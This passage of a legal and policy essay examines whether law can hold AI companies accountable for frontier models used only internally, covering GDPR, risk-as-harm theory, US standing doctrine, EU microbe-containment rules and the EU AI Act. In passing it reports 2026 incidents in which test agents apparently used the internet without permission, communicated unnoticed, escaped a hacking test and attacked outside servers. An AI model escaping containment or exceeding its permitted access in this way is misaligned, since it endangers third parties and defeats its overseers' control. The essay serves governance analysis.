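A company can break EU data protection law without injuring anybody. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines "processing" to include collecting, storing, consulting and using personal data, whether or not the process is automated. Every company that processes personal data needs one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. Estimates of depression are information about health, so the email company would have to meet stricter conditions, even if nobody ever saw the estimates.

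European law took a similar approach before the GDPR. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* explains that data protection law did not distinguish between access by machines and by people, because it assumed that a human was ultimately in charge of all processing. That assumption counts against much of the human-observation view, because someone at the email company decided to look for depression, whether or not anyone read the results.

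A regulator can order a company to stop processing data illegally or to erase it. For the most serious violations, it can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can do this without first finding an injured customer, which is close to what Citron and Solove want for cases whose purpose is deterrence. However, many companies can still analyse data without consent by relying on their legitimate interests.

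The GDPR entitles people to compensation only if a violation has caused them damage, which can be emotional as well as financial. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man claimed €1,000 because he was offended that it had linked him to a particular party, although it had not shared the estimate with anyone else. The court added that national courts may not reject a claim merely because the damage is minor. Someone upset by an unseen file can therefore win compensation in Europe, but must prove that it upset them.

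Whether an outsider has seen the data can still matter. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered a case in which a German electronics shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour. It held that if nobody had read the customer's details, a purely hypothetical fear of misuse was not damage. But later that year, in a case about Facebook users whose details strangers had copied from the site and published, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data can itself be damage, without proof of misuse or anxiety. It suggested that €100 might be a suitable amount. Because those details had become public, the ruling may be of little help to someone whose data has never left the company.

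## Do theories of unseen injury fit frontier models used internally?

Courts have sometimes found a wrong in copying a book or reading a number plate, even though no person had looked at the result. Someone who wants AI companies to answer for what they do internally could use those rulings in an argument by analogy:

1. The law sometimes treats searching, copying or processing as a wrong in itself, even if no person sees the result.
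2. Using a frontier model internally may involve such acts.
3. A company that commits a wrong is answerable for it straight away.
4. Accountability for internal use therefore need not wait for an output that reaches outsiders.

Parts of this argument appear in published work. Several courts and scholars defend the idea that processing can be a wrong in itself, and *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) applies much of that idea to AI training. Under ordinary law, a company must answer for its wrongs. But the conclusion about internal deployment in general is an extrapolation. *Beyond Disclosure* covers only privacy, and Stix and colleagues base their case for overseeing internal use on danger, not on injuries to privacy.

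### Testing the argument

The claim that processing is a wrong in itself fits copyright and EU data protection law well, but American privacy lawsuits often fail because the plaintiff cannot show a concrete injury.

*Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) offers a more general defence. If a machine understands the data it analyses, it breaches people's privacy as a human reader would. If it does not, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person commits the breach.

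The second half of this argument overlooks cases where no person completes anything, such as when a computer scans a message and deletes it. The first half has become more plausible as models have improved. A keyword filter understands nothing, but a frontier model can summarise a couple's quarrel and answer questions about who started it. Whether or not it understands what it reads, it can do much of what a nosy assistant could. Still, people dislike a human reader partly because the reader may remember what they wrote, gossip about it or judge them for it. They have less to fear from a model that keeps nothing and does nothing with what it reads.

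Internal use often involves processing other people's information. A model mostly learns general patterns from its training text, but it can also memorise particular passages, especially rare or repeated ones. Researchers extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some containing names and contact details. KC and colleagues ask whether a model that has memorised someone's medical records has violated that person's privacy if nobody ever extracts them. On one view, memorising is part of processing personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for it from the start. On another, the model is like a database that nobody has yet broken into, and the company's main duty is to keep the information from getting out. KC and colleagues take a position between the two. They think that the company must justify the memorisation, but that the harm becomes more serious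 as the information gets easier to extract or starts to influence decisions in a different setting.

The emphasis on settings comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the context in which people shared it. On this theory, information can move inappropriately without leaving a company. KC and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's agents passing credentials to agents on other tasks. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot about an illness to get advice has not obviously agreed to let the company use that information to train its next model.

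Even so, KC and colleagues count such a movement as a harm only if it has a real effect on the person. In their main example, a cancer survivor confides in a chatbot that remembers past conversations. National law allows the survivor not to tell insurers about the old diagnosis. The chatbot later drafts answers for an insurance form that never mention cancer but do mention regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Each step is lawful, but together they take the information where it should not have gone, which KC and colleagues call a "compositional" harm. A training set that never affected anyone would not meet their definition.

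The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from some internal uses to all of them. For example, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture about points in the plane, which did not require access to anyone's private messages. At most, the analogy supports accountability for internal uses that involve protected information, and it gives no reason to regulate other internal uses.

### An agent that helps to train its successor

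Suppose an AI company stores ten million conversations between users and its chatbot. An internal agent reads them all, copies 50,000 into a training dataset and writes the code that will train the next model. No employee opens a conversation, and nothing leaves the company.

On the human-observation view, the agent's reading injures nobody. The copying is harder to judge, because engineers could now open the training set, and Boyden defended automated scanning only if the computer kept no record. Supporters of this view would have to decide whether people are injured when someone could look at their data, even if nobody does. The code raises no problem because it reveals nothing about any user.

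If processing can itself be an injury, the agent intrudes on all ten million users, including the 9.95 million whose conversations it rejects. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly about drivers whose number plates were on no police list. But these users sent their messages to the company, and its chatbot had to process each one to answer it. They would need to explain why a second reading is an intrusion when the first was not. Their best answer is probably that the purpose has changed, but that fails if they clearly agreed to the new purpose.

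Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for both reading and copying the conversations, and must consider whether training a successor is compatible with its purpose in collecting them. The GDPR does not cover code that contains no personal data, but it applies again when the company runs the code and trains the successor on the 50,000 conversations.

A successor model trained on users' personal details may memorise some of them. The model does not store them as separate records, so the company may be unable to correct or erase one completely when a user asks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has said that whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. The company can therefore still have duties over this information once it is in the new model.

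| Act | Human-observation view | Processing as injury | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ten million conversations | No injury | Injury to every user who did not agree | Needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose |
| Copying 50,000 of them | Depends on whether it is enough that staff could look | Further injury to the users concerned | Same conditions; stricter ones for health data |
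| Writing the training code | No injury | No injury | Not covered if the code contains no personal data |
| Training the successor | No injury unless someone could extract a conversation | Further injury to the users concerned | Covered; the model itself may contain personal data |

Now suppose the company uses no conversations and trains the successor only on licensed textbooks and its own coding exercises. The agent writes the same code, and the new model is extremely good at breaking into hospital networks. The company has processed nobody's personal information and copied nothing without permission, so it did nothing wrong under any of the three approaches. Yet hospitals are in as much danger as if the model had learned from private messages.

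A small program that sorted the ten million conversations by language would arguably intrude on every user, although it could never attack anything. Theories of unseen injury protect people's control over their information or over works they own, so they fit a company that goes through private messages but are a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Extending them to the textbook case would be difficult because a court would have to say whose interest the company had invaded, and nobody has a recognised right to stop others from training a capable model on lawful data.

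### Is exposure to risk a harm?

The hospitals could complain instead that the company has put them in danger. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) argues that exposing people to a risk can harm them even if nothing happens. If so, a company could harm outsiders merely by running a dangerous model. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) sets out the reasoning. People generally want not to be at risk, and on many theories of well-being, frustrating that desire makes their lives worse, whether or not they find out about the risk.

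Bowen agrees that risk matters morally. If someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate, the gun does not fire, and the housemate never learns of it, the player has clearly done something wrong. But Bowen denies that the housemate was harmed. People want to avoid risk mainly because they want to avoid injury, just as a skier wants snow in order to ski. Snow does the skier no good if they never go skiing. Likewise, frustrating someone's wish to avoid a risk does not make their life worse if no injury follows.

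Bowen's other objection concerns how the harms add up. One person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, and another faces a 25% chance of the same shock. If the harm of the shock is 100 and risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first person suffers a harm of 50 before anything happens, and the second suffers 25. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the actual injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. Bowen replies that the shock itself would then make the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, even though it was the same shock.

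The arithmetic should trouble philosophers more than judges, because a judge could refuse to compensate anyone twice. The point about desires is more serious for the law, because it suggests that there is nothing to compensate when no injury follows.

Other defences of the idea also fit internal AI use badly. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose work Bowen discusses, argues that risk reduces people's autonomy. A hidden trap takes away the option of stepping where it lies, even if nobody steps there. Bowen objects that the sleeping housemate does not obviously lose any option. It is just as hard to name an option that a patient loses while a dangerous model runs in a distant data centre. Placani (2016) argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that some risks harm people's dignity, but considers only risks that someone imposes without consent and with the aim of causing harm. That could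 cover an executive who plans to seize power with an internal model, but not a company that runs a careless test.

Bowen's distinction is still useful for AI governance. If creating a serious risk can be wrong without being harmful, a legislature has a good reason to forbid it, even though the people at risk have no loss for a court to compensate.

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs that victims can sue over, mostly follows this distinction. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) notes that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law. Scheuerman (2013) opposes treating risk as an exception. Some courts do award damages for a probability, but only after the injury has happened. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying, a careless doctor raises it to 80%, and the patient dies. Traditionally the family would get nothing, because the patient would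 probably have died anyway. Many courts now award partial damages that reflect the 20 percentage points the doctor added. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman 2026) would extend this approach to all torts. That could help people whose injuries an AI system may have caused, but not people who are only in danger.

In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's suggestion that existing rules on compensation reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. A court that openly adopted this norm would still have to quantify the risk. For frontier models that would be largely guesswork, because the disasters that worry people most have never happened.

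Courts can also order someone to stop before an injury occurs, if the injury is close enough. *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* describes *Fletcher v. Bealey*, an 1885 English case in which a chemical manufacturer had piled waste beside a river, upstream of a paper plant. Nobody disputed that the waste would do damage if it got into the water. The court refused to intervene because the paper plant's owner could not show that this was about to happen.

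### What *Clapper* requires

American federal courts apply a strict version of the same rule. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a US Supreme Court case, lawyers, media organisations and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. They worked with people abroad whom the government probably wanted to watch, and some had stopped having certain conversations by phone or email. An appeals court let them sue because it found that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their messages.

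The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and found that the plaintiffs' injury depended on five uncertain steps. The government would have to target their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the surveillance court's approval and succeed in collecting the contacts' messages, and the plaintiffs would have to be parties to those messages. The plaintiffs also could not rely on the cost of precautions, such as travelling to meet people in person, because anyone could then create a right to sue by spending money. Justice Breyer (2013), dissenting, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

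A hospital that asked a federal court to stop a company from running a powerful internal model would have to prove a similar chain of events. It would have to show that the model can break into hospitals, that the company's safeguards will fail, that the model, or someone who steals it, will then attack hospitals, that this hospital will be among the targets, and that its own defences will fail. Even if each step had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. A judge applying *Clapper* would probably dismiss the case, even though a regulator might reasonably find a 3% chance of a crippled hospital intolerable.

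A footnote in *Clapper* acknowledges that the Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough for standing. But plaintiffs must still prove the facts that create the risk, and here the company would hold nearly all of them. The *Clapper* plaintiffs had the same problem. When someone suggested at the hearing that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting their messages, the Court replied that the plaintiffs had to prove their standing and the government did not have to disprove it. A lawsuit against a company might have a slightly better chance, because the Court is especially strict about standing when a plaintiff asks it to declare another branch of government's actions unconstitutional.

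Victims of an actual intrusion have a stronger case for standing. The American Civil Liberties Union had standing against the same official in 2015 because the government had already collected its phone records, and Hugging Face can likewise point to a real break-in. But a past injury may not entitle them to a court order against future conduct. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024) describes the case of Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police choked unconscious during a traffic stop. Lyons could claim compensation, but the Supreme Court would not let him seek an order against the practice because he could not show that officers were about to choke him again. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face might win damages from OpenAI but be unable to get a federal court to change how OpenAI tests its models.

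The chapter proposes letting any competent person ask a court to stop an unconstitutional search practice, while reserving compensation for people with direct losses. It also proposes applying the Fourth Amendment to private companies. Both proposals contradict current doctrine. If courts adopted them, users could more easily challenge an AI company's searches of their messages. They still wouldn't help a hospital worried about a model trained on textbooks, because there would be no search to challenge.

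### Regulating dangerous work behind closed doors

Some laws control dangerous work even when it has harmed no one. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work done behind barriers that limit the microbes' contact with people and the environment. It applies even if a laboratory sells nothing and no microbe escapes. The EU's stated reasons for the rules include that the risks are not fully known and that escaped microbes can multiply and cross borders. Both reasons would apply to AI models with little change.

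Before starting, a laboratory must assess the risks and put the work into one of four classes, from negligible to high risk. If in doubt, it must normally take the stricter precautions. It must also notify the authorities before using a building for such work for the first time. After that, it can carry out class 1 work without further notice if it keeps records. Class 2 work requires another notification. If the building has already met the requirements for class 2 or higher, the work can then begin at once. Otherwise, it can begin after 45 days unless the authorities object. Class 3 and 4 work requires written consent. If the building has already met the requirements for that class, the authorities have 45 days to decide. Otherwise, they have 90 days.

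No one has to prove an injury at any stage. The authorities can inspect the laboratory and suspend or end the work. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must be in place before the work begins, and information about the plan must be public. The laboratory must report accidents immediately.

Stix and colleagues found comparable rules in several American industries. A laboratory must register with the government just to possess certain dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria. It must also have plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. A manufacturer needs a permit to test a new pesticide before selling it. The rules are lighter for research on small quantities of a new chemical. The manufacturer must assess the health risks and warn people who may come into contact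 with the chemical. A university needs a federal licence to run a research reactor, even if it sells no electricity, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation needed for safety and security.

Stix and colleagues model some of their proposals on these rules, such as limits on who may use an internal system. But they address them to companies and leave government intervention outside their paper's scope. Requiring official consent for internal AI use, as the EU does for risky microbes, would go further than they propose.

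The EU directive defines an accident as a significant and unintended release that could present an immediate or delayed hazard. If a similar reporting rule had covered AI agents in 2026, OpenAI would arguably have had to report an accident in late May, when a team noticed agents using the internet without permission. A regulator could then have suspended the cybersecurity tests weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI might have argued that the release was not significant. A reporting rule also depends on staff recognising what they have seen, and OpenAI's leaders did not yet know in early July that the agents were communicating.

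| | Unseen injury | Risk as harm | Regulation of contained hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | People whose information or work the company used; in Europe, also a regulator | In theory, anyone at risk; in US federal courts, only those facing an imminent injury or perhaps a substantial risk | A public authority |
| When does the duty start? | When the company searches, copies or processes | When the company creates the risk | Before the work begins |
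| What must someone prove? | The act and the lack of permission or legal basis; often also an injury | How large the risk is, who faces it and who created it | That the rules cover the work; the company must then show that its precautions are adequate |
| How much does it burden harmless research? | Little, unless the research uses personal or copyrighted material | Unpredictably, since almost any research carries some risk | Little in the lowest class; possibly months of delay in the highest |

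Regulation is the only one of these approaches that deals well with the model trained on textbooks, because it requires neither a victim nor misused information. Its main drawback is that it burdens research that would never have hurt anyone. The experience with microbes is fairly encouraging. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, summarises a European Commission report on 26 countries between 2009 and 2014. Most of the work was research, and most fell into class 1 or 2, so it did not need the written consent that riskier work requires. The figures do not measure how much research was abandoned or moved elsewhere.

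AI models would be harder to classify than microbes. Biologists often know much about a microbe before they alter it, but a developer may have to run a new model to find out what it can do. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during such tests. If doubt always led to the stricter class, most new frontier models would start near the top. A 90-day wait could then last longer than the period of internal use before release. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a company's secure test environment once and letting the company test new models there, much as the EU allows faster decisions for buildings that have already met its requirements.

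Containment rules are also suited to only some of the dangers, namely theft and agents that break out of tests. They would do little about a model that stays on the company's machines and obeys an executive with bad intentions. The American rules on pathogens come closer to addressing that problem because they also control who may have access. Neither set of rules limits how fast a laboratory may make discoveries, so neither would help much if AI research became too fast for people to supervise.

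## Does the EU AI Act cover a model that is never released?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, may not cover a company that uses its AI model only internally, although the EU's rules on risky microbes cover laboratories that sell nothing. Regulators can use the Act before anyone is injured, but Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes it as "product legislation" because it is built around the supply of AI systems and models. No provision expressly settles whether the Act covers a developer's use of its own model. It probably does cover a frontier model that staff in Europe use for ordinary work. Whether it covers a model still in testing is much less clear, and most of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

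### Systems, models and Article 2(1)

Under Article 2(1), the Act covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the EU, and providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" there. A provider is, roughly, a company, based anywhere, that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. The Act also covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system professionally, and providers and users elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

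A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks well. It becomes a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission, the EU executive body that enforces the rules on these models, says in its guidance that an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model.

Article 2(1)(a) can therefore cover a system in two ways but a model in only one. This matters because the duties aimed at the most capable AI apply to models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the model is capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The provider of such a model must evaluate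 it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Article 3 defines two ways of supplying AI. A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for "distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "own use" are the clearest sign that the Act can apply inside a company. A developer that builds a coding agent and gives it to its engineers in Dublin seems to have put a system into service.

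### The exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company has "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". A frontier model that the company also plans to sell, or that its lawyers use to draft contracts, would not qualify for the exclusion. It is less clear whether a model built only to do AI research would qualify.

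Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's exemption for scientific research, Article 2(6), usually would not apply to a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper base much of their account of EU law on this analysis. Recital 25 of the Act mentions "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and Pistillo infers that Article 2(6) does not protect research aimed at better products. He borrows the distinction between the two from the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, scientific research would include training a deliberately flawed model to study its flaws, or building a small model to find out how such models compute their answers. Using an AI system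 to find better training methods or get more out of the company's chips would be product research.

Pistillo acknowledges the weaknesses of this comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, whereas a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. But EU data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. An AI company could therefore plausibly describe much of its research as scientific, though it would still have to show that it built the model for nothing else.

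Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads it as covering only the work that comes before a system's first use, whether that use is public or internal. On his reading, the exclusion covers a company's experiments while it builds an agent but ends once staff start working with it.

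### What Recital 97 adds

An EU law opens with recitals, which give the legislature's reasons, followed by articles, which contain the binding rules. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a 2026 amendment of the Act, explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Pistillo cites a series of judgments from the EU's Court of Justice to show that a recital cannot override an article. A judge can therefore use Recital 97 to choose between two possible meanings of Article 2(1), but not to give the article a meaning that its words rule out.

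*Recital 97*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, partly fills the gap for models. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A company that connects its own model to software tools and gives the resulting agent to its staff would then have the duties for both models and systems.

As an exception, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are "not essential for providing a product or a service" to anyone else and that the use does not affect "the rights of natural persons". A company that uses a model to tidy up the minutes of its meetings would probably meet both conditions. If it uses the model to choose between job applicants, it affects their rights, even though the applicants don't use the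 model themselves.

Under the next sentence of the recital, the most capable models, those with systemic risk, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the damage they could do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats the absence of systemic risk as a third condition for the internal-use exception, so a company couldn't use the exception for a frontier model. A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply anyway, and that the sentence doesn't bring in a model that Article 2(1) leaves out. But the word "always", so soon after an exception for internal use, favours the Commission's reading.

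### The reading that covers internal use

Together, these provisions make a fairly strong case that the Act can cover a model that is never released. An internal agent is an AI system, and giving it to staff in the EU puts it into service. Recital 97 then treats the model inside it as placed on the market. If the model has systemic risk, the exception for internal processes does not apply.

Pistillo considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" includes any use in the provider's own business. He doubts that this fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would leave little difference between two terms that the Act keeps separate. He finds the argument based on systems more persuasive. He also points out that if the Act excluded models used only internally, it would oddly still cover a company's internal use of a weak, specialised system but not of a frontier model, which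 could do far more damage.

The European Commission's position is close to Pistillo's. Its *General FAQ* states that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disagrees has to be ready to go to court.

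*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raised the question again in September, after OpenAI had disclosed that an internal-only model played the largest part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The article sensibly warns companies that they "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope", but it does not say that the Act certainly applies. The EU could have removed the doubt two months earlier, when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), but did not.

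### The reading that leaves it out

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1) mentions putting systems into service but, for models, mentions only placing them on the market. Legislators who wanted to cover the internal use of models could have repeated "putting into service" there. If they left it out on purpose, Recital 97 cannot extend the Act to that use.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before the provider places them on the market. Recital 97 describes this exclusion more narrowly, as covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, but the word "sole" is not in the definition. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers a model its researchers use every day to build the next one, and that a recital cannot narrow an exclusion set out in an article.

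The exclusion may not cover a model used only internally, because it applies only until the provider places the model on the market, and Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once it is part of a system in service. Each side's reading assumes its own answer to whether internal use counts, and a court will have to settle that question. The Act's purpose probably favours coverage, since the legislature singled out models with systemic risk because of what they could do, although a strict reading of the text favours the developer.

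Companies could also argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only outside the EU. The definition of putting into service requires "own use in the Union", and Pistillo notes that the meaning of that phrase is unclear. A company could keep an unreleased model on American computers and let only its American staff use it. The Act would still cover the system if someone used its output in the EU, for example if the company shared the results of automated research with a team in Paris. But that rule mentions only systems, so the Commission would again have to rely on Recital 97 to apply the Act to the model.

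An intermediate reading is that the Act covers internal work but not tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers argued this after the 2026 incidents, on the grounds that the research exemption excludes testing. This reading fits the text better than a complete exclusion of internal use, because Article 2(8) mentions testing by name while Article 3 mentions own use.

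### A security test and a coding agent

The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for the Commission. OpenAI was running it in a test of hacking ability and had never intended to release it. The agents were AI systems under the Act, but the company can argue that it was measuring what they could do and had not put them into service. Article 2(8) would then exclude the whole test from the Act.

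The Commission could argue that the agents attacked real servers, and that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase fits a planned trial outside the laboratory much better than an escape from a test that OpenAI meant to keep isolated. A better argument might be that OpenAI had already put the prototype into service. A small number of staff used it, and if they used it for ordinary work in the EU, that arguably counts as its first use, so a later test would not have come before it. OpenAI has not said publicly where those people were or what they did with the prototype.

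The Commission would find it easier to act over models that were already on sale in Europe when they misbehaved. Tests of those models cannot count as pre-release testing, and the duties on their providers clearly apply. Some of the models in the 2026 incidents, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also reached customers, so the exact release dates could matter a great deal. The Commission might be able to act over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the prototype, which would be strange because GPT-5.6 Sol played the smaller part.

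Suppose an unreleased model writes the code that runs a company's public chatbot, and some of the engineers who use the model work in Dublin. The company relies on the model's work, so this use is no longer testing. It isn't purely scientific either, so Article 2(6) does not apply. Neither does the exception in Recital 97, because the code is essential to a service for other people. The only remaining argument against coverage is the strict reading of Article 2(1). The Commission would probably win this case, even though this use has harmed nobody, while the test at OpenAI led to a serious break-in.

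The result changes if every engineer who uses the model works in California. The Commission might then argue that Europeans use the system's output whenever they use the chatbot. Pistillo considers only output that a company shares with its own European staff. Extending the idea this far would be awkward, because almost any foreign company that sold software in Europe would bring its internal coding tools under the Act.

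### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its safety chapter sets out what providers of models with systemic risk should do, and much of that work begins long before release. The Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so it can't be used to determine whether the Act covers a model used only internally.

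| What the company must do | When | What follows for a model it never releases |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework describing how it manages systemic risks | For its covered models in general | The main document the Commission would see, but only a "high-level description" |
| Assess and reduce the model's risks | Throughout its life, including development; again after certain changes in computing power or tools | Applies if the Act covers the model |
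| Judge whether the risks are acceptable | Before going on with development, release or use | Applies if the Act covers the model; the company sets the criteria |
| Send a detailed report on the model | When it places the model on the market, with updates after material changes | Not required, unless internal use counts as placing on the market |
| Report serious incidents | Throughout the model's life | Required, according to Kwon and Casper |

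The detailed report is the most useful of these documents for anyone worried about AI research automation. It must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Kwon and Casper conclude that, because the report is tied to placing a model on the market, European regulators may learn about a company's general policy and any eventual accidents, but not what its internal models can do.

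That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97. They accept that a model inside an internal system "should be considered" to be on the market. If so, the company should arguably send the report when it starts using the system, and the gap would be much smaller. The Commission could state its view without waiting for a court to rule.

Even a covered company has considerable freedom to define its own levels of risk and decide which it will accept. It could therefore judge internal use safer than public release and apply weaker safeguards to it. The company must update its report if it has reason to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. But an internal model may gain a tool one week and some extra training the next, and the company could judge each change too small to require an update.

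The duty to assess risks during development may also depend, oddly, on whether a company plans to release the model. Suppose a company is testing two identical models and plans to sell one in six months but never release the other. It must already be assessing the risks of the first. Whether it has any duties for the second depends on whether the Act covers internal use, even though either model could escape during testing and the company can change its plans at any time.

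The Commission may not learn that the second model exists. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or once the provider knows that it will. The *General FAQ* ties this duty to "developing" such a model in one place, and to models that a company is going to place on the EU market in another. If the duty covers only models going to market, a developer that intends to keep its model internal would not have to notify the Commission.

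### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer all happened before that date. The *General FAQ* says that during the first year the AI Office would assume that companies that had signed the Code were acting in good faith, even if they did not yet keep every commitment. Both companies could rely on that promise if the Commission tried to fine them for what they did in the spring and early summer. It would protect them less against complaints about what they did, or failed to report, from August onwards.

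The Commission has come closest to applying the Act to internal use in incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI did not report the attack on RubyGems in May, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI should have. The Commission's position makes sense only if the duty to report can apply to agents a company runs for its own purposes.

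In September the Commission expressed the same view in general terms, telling Soares that the provider of an advanced model must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This matches the Code but is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development and testing before release. One way to reconcile them is to require a company that puts a model on the market to show that it managed the risks all along. That would still leave out a model that is never released.

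The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to a speech on 9 October by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, noted that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

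On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open before the end of the month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still studying the replies. It wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU, which would strengthen its claim to act.

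Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would be easiest to argue if the Commission could connect the failure to a model the company also sells, because it could then say the company had neglected a duty it undoubtedly had. For the prototype alone, the Commission would have to persuade a court to read Article 2(8) contrary to its apparent meaning.

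Even if the AI Office succeeded, its strongest powers would be of limited use against an internal model. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies suit products on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can reply that it has shut the model down and is using another. OpenAI had stopped using its prototype by 25 July, a week before the AI Office could have ordered anything. Pandit would prefer regulators to set conditions for future work, such as no internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. This would resemble the EU's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, except that the authorities would step in after an escape.

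## What do American statutes require of internal use?

Three American states have passed laws that expressly give AI developers duties over models they use internally. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect in stages from the same date. All three can cover a model that the company never puts on the market. Whether European law can do so is still open to argument. The duties in the state laws are mostly to write things down and send them to the state. The EU requires official consent for work with dangerous microbes, but none of the three state laws requires it before a company runs a dangerous model.

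### Who California's law covers

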